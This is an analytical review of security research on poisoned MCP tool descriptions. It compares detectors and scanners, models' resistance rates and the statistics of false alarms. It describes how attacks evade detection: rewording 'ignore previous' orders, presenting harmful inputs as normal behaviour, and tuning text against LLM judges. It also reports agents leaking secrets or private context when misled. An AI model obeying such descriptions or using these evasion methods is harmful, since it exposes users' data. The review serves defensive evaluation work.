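Both tests of Cisco's rules covered only part of the scanner. Mattsson and colleagues imported only the rules, and King and colleagues left out the LLM judge and Cisco's commercial detection service. An LLM judge might well recognise a reworded command, but these results don't show whether Cisco's does. The scanner can also inspect a server's source code, which might have exposed some of the 52 servers whose text was unchanged.

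Still, many users probably run the scanner much as these studies did. The quick-start commands for scanning a server in Cisco's documentation select only the pattern rules, and the keys for the other two engines are optional.

### How far the models themselves resisted

At present, defence against malicious tool descriptions depends mostly on the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related weaknesses to four organisations that maintain frameworks or MCP software, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what a server provides and was the wrong place for validation. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and its AutoGen framework's documentation describes such servers as trusted.

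In the experiments with real agents, each trial connected an agent to a malicious server and to an honest one with five tools for files and web requests. A shared folder held a planted secret, and the user asked for something harmless. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid trials, and in 255 of these the secret verifiably reached the attacker's address. The second figure understates the danger, because about half of the successful attacks ended in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing further. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the trials had the same outcome.

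The table gives the results for ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
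| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 also issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. These refusals alert the user that something is wrong with the tool, a benefit the success rate doesn't measure. A model that silently ignores a planted order protects the user in that session but leaves the malicious server installed. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in only 17 of the 453 trials in which the attack failed.

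The 0.4% attack success rate for Claude Fable 5 is based on 465 trials. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded another 68 as errors because the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Counting every error as a successful attack would raise the rate to 13.5%. That would be harsh, since the attack failed in those trials, but the protection came from a filter outside the model, and the user's harmless request failed too.

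Models also played no part in some of the other resisted trials. The framework Pydantic AI does not allow two tools to have the same name. Malicious servers in 14 scenarios reused the name of an honest tool, so this rule ended 250 trials before any model received the description, and all of them count as resisted.

Neither size nor release date predicts the results well. The three newest Claude models stayed below 2%, far better than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. DeepSeek's two models were 40 percentage points apart. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main reason is how much each provider invests in alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure how often each model completes the same tasks without an attack, so a model that is poor at using tools could look resistant.

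They acknowledge another possible explanation. The scenarios build on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. Those models could then lose some of their resistance when a command is worded in an unfamiliar way, much as the fixed rules do.

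## Tests on descriptions that contain no overt command

Fixed rules struggled with reworded commands. Other studies have tested detectors on descriptions that mislead the agent with little or no trace of a command. Trained classifiers, perplexity filters, known-answer detection and the few LLM judges tested missed nearly all of these descriptions. But some of these tests are much smaller than their percentages suggest, and none of the judges named in them is a 2026 model.

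### The same tasks with and without a command

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it includes descriptions with and without overt commands. In each task, the attacker wants the agent to put a harmful value into one of a tool's inputs. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a project report, and the agent would open a private key instead. Some descriptions contain a command to use the harmful value, while those in GRAFT, the paper's own attack, present it as part of the tool's normal behaviour.

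The 109 tasks that Dai and colleagues report come from three public collections of attacks on MCP tools: 16 from MCP Security Bench, 18 from MCP-SafetyBench and 75 from MCPTox, which Mattsson and colleagues used to test Cisco's rules. Dai and colleagues ran five detectors on every version of the descriptions: Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's classifier, MCP-Shield, Snyk's Agent Scan and Cisco's MCP Scanner.

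Two of the commanding versions contain the same order but present it differently. One introduces it with a phrase telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and the other encloses it in tags that mark it as important. Comparing them comes close to the direct test of rewording that the studies of fixed rules lacked. The table shows how many of the 75 MCPTox descriptions each detector flagged, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

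| Detector | Order after an "ignore previous" phrase | Order inside emphasis tags | Harmful value presented as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 (100%) | 2 (2.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Protect AI's classifier | 66 (88.0%) | 25 (33.3%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| *MCP-Shield* | 8 (10.7%) | 75 (100%) | 5 (6.7%) |
| Snyk's Agent Scan | 28 (37.3%) | 33 (44.0%) | 10 (13.3%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 13 (17.3%) | 13 (17.3%) | 10 (13.3%) |
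| At least one of the five | 75 (100%) | 75 (100%) | 14 (18.7%) |

Prompt Guard 2 and *MCP-Shield* gave opposite results on the two commanding versions, even though the order and the harm were the same in both. In the two smaller collections, Prompt Guard 2 flagged all 34 orders with the "ignore previous" phrase and none of the 34 in emphasis tags, while *MCP-Shield* did the reverse. A developer who tested either detector on only one version would conclude that it was either perfect or nearly useless.

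With the overt command removed, Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 75 malicious descriptions and Protect AI's classifier flagged one. Each classifier flagged 1.3% of the benign descriptions that Dai and colleagues took from MCPTox, so neither flagged malicious descriptions at a higher rate than benign ones.

Cisco's results were different. Its scanner flagged 13 descriptions in each version with a command and ten in the version without one, so the packaging did not affect the total and the command affected it only a little. Dai and colleagues don't explain this, but the scanner may have reacted to the harmful value itself, such as the location of a sensitive file, which an attacker may have to mention however the rest of the description is worded. That would fit the rules described earlier that look for sensitive files and system access. It would also mean that the scanner can catch some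 attacks without an overt command if what the attacker wants looks dangerous in the text, though a false claim about exchange rates contains nothing like that.

Dai and colleagues name the Cisco scanner but don't say which of its engines they ran, so the result can't be attributed to the pattern rules alone or treated as a test of Cisco's LLM judge.

GRAFT succeeded in 88.0% of the MCPTox tests with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and no filter. Blocking every description that any of the five detectors flagged reduced this to 72.0%. The same filter reduced the success rate of the "ignore previous" version from 75.0% to zero.

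### How much zero out of 16 can show

None of the five detectors flagged any of the 16 GRAFT descriptions on MCP Security Bench or the 18 on MCP-SafetyBench. Dai and colleagues report both detection rates as 0.0%, which is more precise than such small samples can support.

Suppose the five detectors together have a true chance p of catching a description of this kind. If the descriptions are independent, the probability that they miss all 16 is (1 − p)¹⁶. With p at 10%, that happens in about 19% of such tests. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which the probability falls to 2.5%:

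p = 1 − 0.025^(1/16) ≈ 0.206

A result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with any true detection rate from zero to about 21%, and 0 out of 18 with any rate from zero to about 19%. The interval for the 14 out of 75 on MCPTox runs from about 11% to 29%, which overlaps with both ranges.

If the two small collections are combined, detectors with a true detection rate of 18.7% would miss all 34 descriptions less than once in a thousand tests, so the detection rate on them is probably lower than on MCPTox. But the intervals are still too narrow, because they treat every description as an independent trial. The set of 16 tools and the set of 18 each come from only five servers, and one method produced all the attack text.

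Snyk's scanner flagged none of the 340 descriptions in the two small collections, which covered all ten attack methods in the study and included 34 descriptions with a plain order to ignore previous instructions. Cisco's scanner also missed those 34, although it flagged some longer attacks. We can learn little about attacks without a command from a detector that finds none of them but also misses the most obvious version.

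An attack could keep its command and still have no descriptions flagged. Dai and colleagues also tested AttackMove, an earlier method that automatically refines explicit commands. The table shows how many descriptions at least one of the five detectors flagged.

| Version | MCP Security Bench (of 16) | MCP-SafetyBench (of 18) | MCPTox (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order after an "ignore previous" phrase | 16 | 18 | 75 |
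| Order inside emphasis tags | 16 | 18 | 75 |
| Order refined by AttackMove | 0 | 1 | 37 |
| Harmful value presented as normal | 0 | 0 | 14 |

In the small collections, a well-worded order evaded the detectors practically as often as a description with no order. The two differ clearly only on MCPTox, with 37 detections for well-worded orders and 14 for descriptions with no order. The evidence that removing the command makes detection harder than rewording it does therefore comes mainly from MCPTox's 75 tasks. This evidence is fairly good, because even the least-detected of the study's nine other methods triggered at least one detector on 28 MCPTox descriptions.

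GRAFT's descriptions contain some commanding language. Dai and colleagues counted words meant to override or control the agent and found an average of 0.3 per description, compared with 4.0 in the "ignore previous" version. Up to three in ten of GRAFT's descriptions could therefore contain such a word. Dai and colleagues don't report whether the 14 that the detectors caught were among them. If they were, the detection rate for descriptions with no commanding language would be lower than 18.7%.

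Among the ten methods, those with more override words tended to have higher detection rates, with a correlation of 0.67. Dai and colleagues call this moderate evidence, but it may be weaker than that. With ten data points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.91, and three of the methods are close variants of one another. The paired comparison on MCPTox is more convincing because it changes the wording while keeping the tasks the same.

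### Tools that collect the user's context

None of the detectors in GRAFT's test is known to have used an LLM judge. Jia and colleagues tested two detectors that did in their study of ContextLeak, an attack in which a plausible tool description leads the agent to put private context (the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of installed tools) into the tool's inputs. They generated 200 malicious tools and took 200 benign ones from the simulated users in their experiments.

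Jia and colleagues ran four detectors on the names and descriptions of their test tools: DataSentinel, the original Prompt Guard, PromptArmor, and the stage of Ant Group's MCPScan that reads descriptions. The last two are the judges. They left out MCPScan's code analysis because the test tools' code was harmless.

The false-negative rates ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, and no false-positive rate exceeded 0.02. Jia and colleagues don't state whether they used 200 malicious tools for each type of context or 200 altogether. The false-positive rates suggest 200 benign tools per type. If the benign tools had been split into three groups of 66 or 67, no whole numbers of false alarms could have produced both the 1% and the 2% reported for the same group. The following counts assume 200 malicious and 200 benign tools per type, and each could be off by about one because the published rates have only two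 decimals.

| Detector | Malicious tools flagged: prompt / history / tool list | Benign tools flagged: prompt / history / tool list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (original) | 0 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| DataSentinel | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| PromptArmor | 0 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MCPScan, metadata stage | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 2 |

In total, the four detectors correctly raised about 12 flags in 2,400 checks of malicious tools and falsely raised about 18 in 2,400 checks of benign ones. For three of them, a flagged tool was more likely to be benign than malicious. The fourth, PromptArmor, raised about ten flags, all on malicious tools, so a user could have trusted them, but it missed more than 98% of the attacks.

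PromptArmor's error rates on AgentDojo were below 1%, but the absence of a command may not account for all of this large difference. The attack text in AgentDojo was in tool results, not descriptions, and the judge may have been a different model. Jia and colleagues describe PromptArmor's judge only as a reasoning model and don't name the model that answered MCPScan's prompt. They also don't report how these detectors performed on tools with overt commands, a control that Dai and colleagues included, so their results don't show how well the same set-up handled the easier task.

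DataSentinel's low false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that it flagged at least 85% of benign descriptions, which led them to exclude it from their main test.

With 200 tools per type, sampling error is small. If the tools were independent, missing all 200 would put the upper limit for the true detection rate at about 1.8%. The limited variety of the descriptions creates more uncertainty, because one trained model wrote every malicious one. The test shows that the detectors miss this family of attacks almost completely, but it doesn't establish a 1.8% limit for plausible descriptions in general.

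The harm a missed description can do depends on the agent. Jia and colleagues connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sets of 20 tools that each included one malicious tool. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, compared with about five expected by chance. When it chose that tool, it passed on text very close in meaning to the private context. The attacker had trained the attack on a small open model, without access to Claude.

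These 100 attacks came from a separate training run that targeted the agent's memory, and Jia and colleagues don't report running the detectors on them, so it would be wrong to multiply the two results and conclude that 22% of undetected tools succeed. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment with planted orders, the newest Claude models almost never obeyed, but that left open whether a description without orders could mislead a recent model. In these trials, descriptions that merely sounded reasonable did mislead a recent commercial model, Sonnet 4.6. Shaikh and Montaruli's published results don't include Sonnet 4.6, so the two experiments can't be compared directly.

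### Descriptions that only make a tool attractive

The attacks discussed so far aim at a harmful value or at private data. The false currency tool from the start of this report has a simpler purpose, which is to get the agent to choose it. Three studies examine attacks of this kind, but they test detectors much less thoroughly.

In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present ToolHijacker, an attack that makes an agent find and select the attacker's tool for a particular task. They say its descriptions contain no instructions unrelated to that task. They tested three detectors: a perplexity filter, a windowed version that scores short stretches of text separately, and the original known-answer detection, without the training that DataSentinel adds.

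The tests used two research collections of tools, MetaTool with 199 benign descriptions and ToolBench with 9,650. Each collection received only seven malicious descriptions at a time, one for each target task. The attack has two versions, so there were 14 malicious descriptions per collection in total.

| Detector | Caught in MetaTool (of 14) | Caught in ToolBench (of 14) | False alarms in MetaTool (of 199) | False alarms in ToolBench (of 9,650) |
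|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 1 | 2 | about 82 |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 4 | 2 | 0 | about 289 |

Known-answer detection missed all seven descriptions in each of the four tests, a false-negative rate of 100%. This figure is imprecise because a single detection would have lowered the rate in that test by 14 percentage points. For one test, the 95% interval for the true detection rate extends to 41%. Getting the same result in all four tests makes a rate that high unlikely, although the two versions share their target tasks and so aren't fully independent.

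The windowed filter did best, with six detections out of 28. Five came from the version of the attack that tends to produce less readable text and one from the version that produces ordinary sentences, as one would expect from a detector of odd wording. On ToolBench, the filter made two correct detections and raised about 289 false alarms, so a reviewer would have had to check around 145 flagged tools to find each malicious one.

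*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity as a way to detect an attack that rewrites a tool's name and description so that agents call it more often than equally capable competitors. With DeepSeek's model as the agent, the attack raised the average share of calls going to the attacker's tool from 20% to 82%. The paper used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compute the perplexity of the rewritten descriptions and of the original ones from ToolBench.

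On average, the rewritten descriptions were slightly easier to predict than the originals, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. Sneh and colleagues point out that reversing the filter to reject text with unusually low perplexity would penalise honest descriptions for being too normal.

Length was more promising, because the rewritten descriptions were typically much longer than the originals. When Sneh and colleagues plotted length against perplexity, the two kinds formed largely separate clusters. They suggest that a small classifier could use both measures, but they didn't build one, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown.

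Such a classifier might fail outside the test. People wrote the originals and a language model wrote the rewritten versions, and Sneh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger classifiers of this kind would in effect be detecting AI-written text. Many honest developers now use AI to write documentation. Length has a similar weakness, since honest tool makers who follow Anthropic's advice also write long descriptions. The length limit in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught only two attack scenarios.

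The third study, *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), concerns tools whose names, descriptions and input fields appeal to the agent so strongly that it prefers them to legitimate ones. The two defences in its main experiments work through the agent's prompt and don't scan descriptions, so they yield no recall figure. One rewrites the user's request and leaves the tool's description unchanged. The other, which is closer to detection, adds a rule to the system prompt telling the agent to reject tools that look adversarial or abnormal.

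The warning helped little when the attacker knew what kind of work the agent did. Across four models, it reduced the attack success rate by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points, leaving rates of 77% to 94%. It helped more against attacks that weren't tailored to the agent's work, with reductions of 5.6 to 22.3 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate roughly halved, from 23.1% to 11.2%. Even in these cases, the agent may not have recognised the tool as malicious, since a general warning could also make it more reluctant to call unfamiliar tools.

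None of the three studies reports how often a trained classifier such as Prompt Guard, an MCP scanner or a separate LLM judge flags a description that, like the currency tool's, only makes a tool look better than it is. The failures of Prompt Guard and PromptArmor on ContextLeak suggest a low rate, since those descriptions were also plausible even though they concealed more, but this is an inference from a different attack.

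### Results in favour of stronger judges and combined detectors

Li and colleagues obtained much higher detection rates with LLM judges. They tested two judging methods: AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Oracle, which came from earlier research on malicious tools. They ran both on hand-written attacks from MCPTox and on versions that their own system, MCP-ITP, had tuned to escape detection. The table gives the share of malicious descriptions each method flagged in the setting with OpenAI's o1-mini.

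| Judging method | Hand-written attacks | Tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Oracle | 77.4% | 31.4% |

The model named in these results appears to be the judge, because Li and colleagues also report detection rates for Qwen3-14B, which isn't on their list of attacked agents. If so, the same model flagged more than four times as many hand-written attacks under one method as under the other, so the judging method can matter a great deal. The rates that Jia and colleagues found for two judges aren't necessarily the limit of what LLM judges can do.

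Detection also seems to depend on the choice of model. Under Oracle, Qwen3-14B flagged 22.0% of the tuned attacks, and o1-mini flagged 31.4%. Li and colleagues had used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to simulate a detector during tuning, and they list higher detection by stronger judge models as a limitation of their attack.

This evidence has two limits. MCP-ITP's descriptions still contain instructions, so the experiment shows that a judge can recognise many disguised orders, including some that fixed rules would probably miss. It doesn't show that the same judge would recognise a false claim. Li and colleagues also report detection rates only for malicious tools. Oracle's 77.4% rate would be much less useful if Oracle also flagged a large share of honest descriptions, many of which contain instructions too.

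Dai and colleagues provide further evidence that one detector may catch an attacker who escapes another. The AttackMove descriptions had been refined to evade Prompt Guard, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged only one of the 75 on MCPTox, while Snyk's scanner flagged 32. Dai and colleagues also rebuilt MCP-ITP for their own tasks, using an LLM judge during tuning. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 39 of the resulting 75 descriptions, and at least one of the five detectors flagged 48.

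Running several detectors therefore makes sense against attackers who keep the command and polish its wording. It would also have raised few false alarms in this test. Four of the detectors each flagged 1.3% of the benign descriptions from MCPTox and Snyk's flagged none, so running all five would have flagged about 5% at most. None of the five raised a false alarm on the two smaller collections.

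Combining detectors helped much less against GRAFT, even though Dai and colleagues produced its descriptions without consulting any detector. On MCPTox, Cisco's and Snyk's scanners each caught 10 descriptions, and adding the other three detectors brought the total to no more than 14. Detectors complement one another when they look for different signs of a command, so combining them helps less when most of those signs are missing.

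The most important unknown in these results is how well a current model would do as the judge. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, and Qwen3-14B dates from 2025. Dai and colleagues used 2026 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, but as agents under attack. A newer judge may well notice implausible claims that o1-mini would accept. Li and colleagues' results show a trend in that direction for disguised orders.

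More capable models aren't necessarily more suspicious, though. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, agents running on GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool more often than those running on GPT-4.1, for all three types of context. Those agents were trying to complete a task and nobody had asked them to look for deception, so a dedicated judge could behave differently. A fair test would give a current model both GRAFT's and ContextLeak's descriptions, along with honest descriptions that are as detailed and promote their tools as strongly.

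## False alarms on ordinary tools and surveys of public servers

Lowering a scanner's threshold or broadening its rules can catch attacks it would otherwise miss, but it also flags more harmless tools, because their descriptions share many features with attacks. Harmless tools probably far outnumber poisoned ones on public servers, so even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true detections.

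### Honest descriptions that read like orders

Shaikh and Montaruli took most of their 125 benign descriptions from well-known public servers, including GitHub's and the MCP project's own reference servers. Their rule scanner flagged nine of them. Six of the nine only named another tool on the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". This wording matches the scanner's pattern for instructions, but it is useful because an agent with several file tools needs to know which one suits each job.

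The other three false alarms came from the checks for encoded content and excessive length. Dropping both checks would have cut the false-positive rate from 7.2% to 4.8% without losing any detections in this test. A scanner could also ignore references to tools on the same server, which would presumably remove most of the other six false alarms, but it would then miss any attack that misuses one of those tools.

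The 7.2% rate comes from nine alarms in 125 descriptions, so its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 13%. Descriptions from one server tend to share a style, which widens the interval further.

### Opposite results for DataSentinel

Test results on false alarms disagree most for DataSentinel, the detector that checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The table compares the two conflicting tests, one by Dai and colleagues and the other by Jia and colleagues.

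| | Dai and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the benign tools | Three collections built to test attacks on MCP tools | Simulated users' tools, by default from ToolBench |
| Benign tools that DataSentinel flagged | 100%, 85.5% and 90.0% | 1%, 0% and 0% |
| Benign tools that the other text detectors flagged | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 2% |

Dai and colleagues suggest that the detector reacts to the ordinary style of tool descriptions, which are often phrased as instructions, such as "Execute the SQL statement". If so, the choice of benign tools could strongly affect the false alarm rate. ToolBench covers fields such as email, finance, music and weather, and its descriptions may more often state what a service returns than give an order. This explanation fits the earlier ToolHijacker tests, where known-answer detection without DataSentinel's extra training raised only about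 one false alarm on 9,650 ToolBench descriptions.

Style alone may not explain such a large gap, though, and the two groups may also have run the detector differently. Its result depends on which trained model the tester loads, how the tester appends the description to the key task, and how closely the output must match the key. A mistake in any of these could push the result towards 0% or 100%. Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong co-created DataSentinel, so they should know how to run it. They also have a stake in its reputation, but it did poorly in their test.

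The published results don't establish why the two tests differ. Running the same copy of the detector on both sets of benign tools would show whether the difference came from the tools or the set-up. Neither result supports using DataSentinel to screen tool descriptions, because it let nearly everything through in one test and would have blocked most benign tools in the other, however many malicious ones it caught.

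### Scanners that read code as well as text

In a test of scanners that also inspect a tool's program, false-positive rates were much higher than those of most text detectors. For *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote a system that generates tools with malicious code, covering 13 kinds of harmful behaviour such as stealing credentials or deleting files. They then inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools, which kept their original interfaces and still did their advertised jobs. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 public code repositories, served as the benign sample.

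Three of their detectors, Cisco's MCP Scanner, Ant Group's MCPScan and Tencent's A.I.G. (AI-Infra-Guard), analyse both code and descriptions. The other three analyse only code: VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, and Bandit and Semgrep, which look for risky patterns in source code. The overall rates below, for the three that also analyse descriptions, are calculated from the rates Hu and colleagues published for each behaviour and each category of tool.

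| Scanner | Tools with inserted malicious code flagged | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's A.I.G. | 37% | 38% |
| Ant Group's MCPScan | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 37% | 0.6% |

All three scanners caught the same share of the malicious tools, but Tencent's and Ant Group's flagged benign repositories about as often as malicious ones, so a flag from either was almost uninformative. Hu and colleagues found that some behaviours were easier to detect inside a real tool than on their own, which they attribute partly to the false alarms that real tools cause anyway. MCPScan, for example, caught none of the standalone tools that inject false database records, but flagged 32% of the real tools with the same code inserted.

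Tencent's scanner flagged 22% to 47% of the benign repositories, depending on the type of tool, and MCPScan flagged 26% to 59%. Some of the highest and lowest rates come from very small categories, but MCPScan also flagged 55% of the 75 repositories for file tools.

These are rates per repository, and a repository held about four tools on average. If alarms on separate tools were independent, a 37% rate per repository would correspond to roughly 10% per tool. Independence is a crude assumption because tools in one repository share code, but the conversion shows why these figures can't be compared directly with rates for single descriptions.

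Most of MCPScan's false alarms probably came from its code analysis. When Jia and colleagues ran only the stage that reads descriptions, it flagged 1% of their benign tools. At that rate, it would flag about 4% of repositories with four tools each. The two benign samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but citing MCPScan's 36% as the false-positive rate of a text scanner would be a mistake.

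Hu and colleagues also tested a combination that flags a tool if any of the six detectors does. It had the highest accuracy, 81.4%, but flagged about 66% of the benign repositories. Flagging more tools tends to raise accuracy on this test because 86% of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%.

The benign tools came from public directories, so some might actually have been malicious. Two of the researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen tools that the combination had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour. Undiscovered attacks therefore can't account for many of the false alarms.

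### Cisco's judge and tools with dangerous jobs

Cisco's scanner did far better than the other two in that test, but it raised many more false alarms in another. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system for finding taint-style vulnerabilities, which are programming flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command. They tested both on 130 servers with known flaws of this kind and 130 without them.

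Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4 as its LLM judge, flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers (26.9%) and 32 of the others (24.6%). Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the judge, which relies on tool descriptions rather than code. It labelled tools unsafe for having powerful but legitimate functions. It also couldn't detect most of the real flaws, because they lay in how the code handled its inputs.

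The comparison provides little evidence of how well the judge detects poisoned descriptions, which was not its task. A server counted as "benign" if two experts had found no exploitable flaw of this kind in its code. The experts didn't check whether its descriptions misled agents, though poisoned descriptions are unlikely to explain 32 alarms among 130 servers.

A judge that treats powerful tools as malicious also gives developers a reason to describe them vaguely. A plain statement that a tool deletes files or runs commands may trigger a warning, while a vaguer description of the same tool may pass, even though agents and users need the plain statement more.

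Five tests now give false-positive rates for Cisco's scanner, and they range from below 1% to nearly 25%.

| Test | What a flag applies to | False-positive rate | Engines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Repository | 0.6% | Described as rules, an LLM and Cisco's detection service |
| Dai and colleagues | Description | 0% to 1.3% | Not specified |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Description | 6.4% | Pattern rules |
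| King and colleagues | Session | 16.3% | Pattern rules |
| Sun and colleagues | Server | 24.6% | Included the LLM judge |

The false-positive rates vary partly because some are counted per server or session, which usually involves several descriptions, and each description is another chance for a false alarm. The lowest rate also applies to groups of tools, so this can't explain it. Differences in versions, engines, judge models and benign samples must account for much of the remaining variation. A false-positive rate for "the Cisco scanner" therefore means little without the configuration that produced it.

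### Why lowering the threshold backfires

This example applies Shaikh and Montaruli's figures to 1,000 hypothetical tool descriptions, ten of them malicious, and treats their 44% detection rate per attack scenario as if it were recall. The scanner would catch 4.4 of the ten malicious descriptions on average. It would also flag 7.2% of the 990 honest ones, or about 71. Its precision would be 4.4 / (4.4 + 71.3), or about 6%, so a reviewer would read about 17 flagged descriptions to find one malicious one.

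The other two rows of the table use invented rates to show what might happen if the same scanner became more or less suspicious.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the test | 44% | 7.2% | 4.4 | 71 | 6% |
| More suspicious | 80% | 20% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| Less suspicious | 20% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 17% |

The stricter setting catches between three and four more attacks but raises about 127 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged tools. A company that approves a few new tools a month could have someone read every flagged description. An agent that automatically refuses flagged tools would lose a fifth of all legitimate tools. A user who sees that many warnings will soon click through them, as people already do with approval dialogs.

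To make half of its flags correct at 44% recall, the scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.44%, a sixteenth of the measured one. The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flagged description is malicious = odds before the scan × (recall / false-positive rate)

In the illustration, the odds that a tool is malicious are 10 to 990 before the scan, and a flag multiplies them by 44 / 7.2, or about six. A lower threshold flags more attacks, but it improves the odds that a flagged tool is malicious only if recall rises by a larger proportion than the false-positive rate.

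This is an especially serious problem for attacks without an overt command. In the ContextLeak test, malicious tools were flagged slightly less often than benign ones, so a flagged tool was slightly less likely to be malicious than an unflagged one. Lowering the threshold can help only if malicious descriptions tend to score higher than honest ones. The ToolTweak experiment with perplexity did not find that tendency.

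The assumed share of malicious descriptions, one in a hundred, may be too high. Hu and colleagues cite a concurrent study of real tools that found that malicious ones are rare. If the true share were one in a thousand, precision in the first row would fall to about 0.6%.

### What surveys of public servers count

Surveys that scan thousands of servers at once often report alarming headline figures. The largest, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), collected 64,611 different MCP servers and made more than 37,000 of them testable at runtime. Existing scanners reported 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also gave clearly inconsistent results, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the signals were unreliable.

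A server with several alerts is risky if even one of them is right, so it doesn't follow that half of the flagged servers were safe. "Risky" also covers much more than poisoned descriptions, so the 96.89% isn't an estimate of how common tool poisoning is.

Counting servers instead of tools inflates such figures. The security company Island examined 33,563 server builds with 475,865 tools, an average of about 14 per build, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*. If a scanner wrongly flagged 7.2% of honest descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag at least one description on about 65% of honest servers with 14 tools:

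1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁴ ≈ 0.65

Island reported at least one finding above the informational level in 49% of builds, and a match with a rule it prioritised for security review in 36%. It did not present these matches as confirmed vulnerabilities. The calculation shows that a scanner can flag a high share of servers even when none are malicious. It doesn't show that Island's findings were false, because Island used different rules.

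Surveys also use "false positive rate" in different senses. Cankurt ran Cisco's rules on 33 servers with 433 tools, judged 6 of 27 detections to be genuine concerns, and reported a false positive rate of roughly 78%. This is the share of alerts that were wrong, so precision was 22%. The rules flagged at most about 5% of the benign tools, a figure that assumes each of the 21 false alerts concerned a different tool. Comparing the 78% with Shaikh and Montaruli's 7.2% would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that Cisco's rules were ten times worse.

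Researchers who confirm their findings report much smaller numbers. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by AI were exploitable. Sun and colleagues ran their system on 39,884 repositories and counted a vulnerability only if an agent could trigger it with a visible effect. They found 106 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Both results concern flaws in code, so they are not estimates of how many descriptions are poisoned, but they show that the number of reported problems can fall sharply once someone tests the alerts.

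### What a poisoning rate of 5.5% could mean

Hasan, Li and colleagues' *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025) surveyed 1,899 open-source servers, using programs that examined them without running a full attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a later census of MCP servers, calls this method a hybrid static pipeline. The survey found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and, according to Huang and colleagues, tool poisoning in 5.5%.

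It is tempting to read this as one poisoned server in 18. But an automated survey measures the share of servers that its scanner flags, which mixes true detections with false alarms. If π is the true share of poisoned servers, r the scanner's recall and f its false-positive rate, the expected share of flagged servers q is:

q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for the true share gives:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

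The table applies this to a flagged share of 5.5%. The recall and false-positive rates are assumed, not measured for the scanner used in the survey.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Implied share of poisoned servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 28% |
| 40% | 0% | 14% |
| 40% | 3% | 7% |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0% |

The same survey result could therefore occur if no servers were poisoned or if more than a quarter were. The assumed rates are not extreme, since in Mattsson and colleagues' test, Cisco's rules caught about a fifth of the poisoned descriptions, and their false-positive rate alone exceeded 5.5%.

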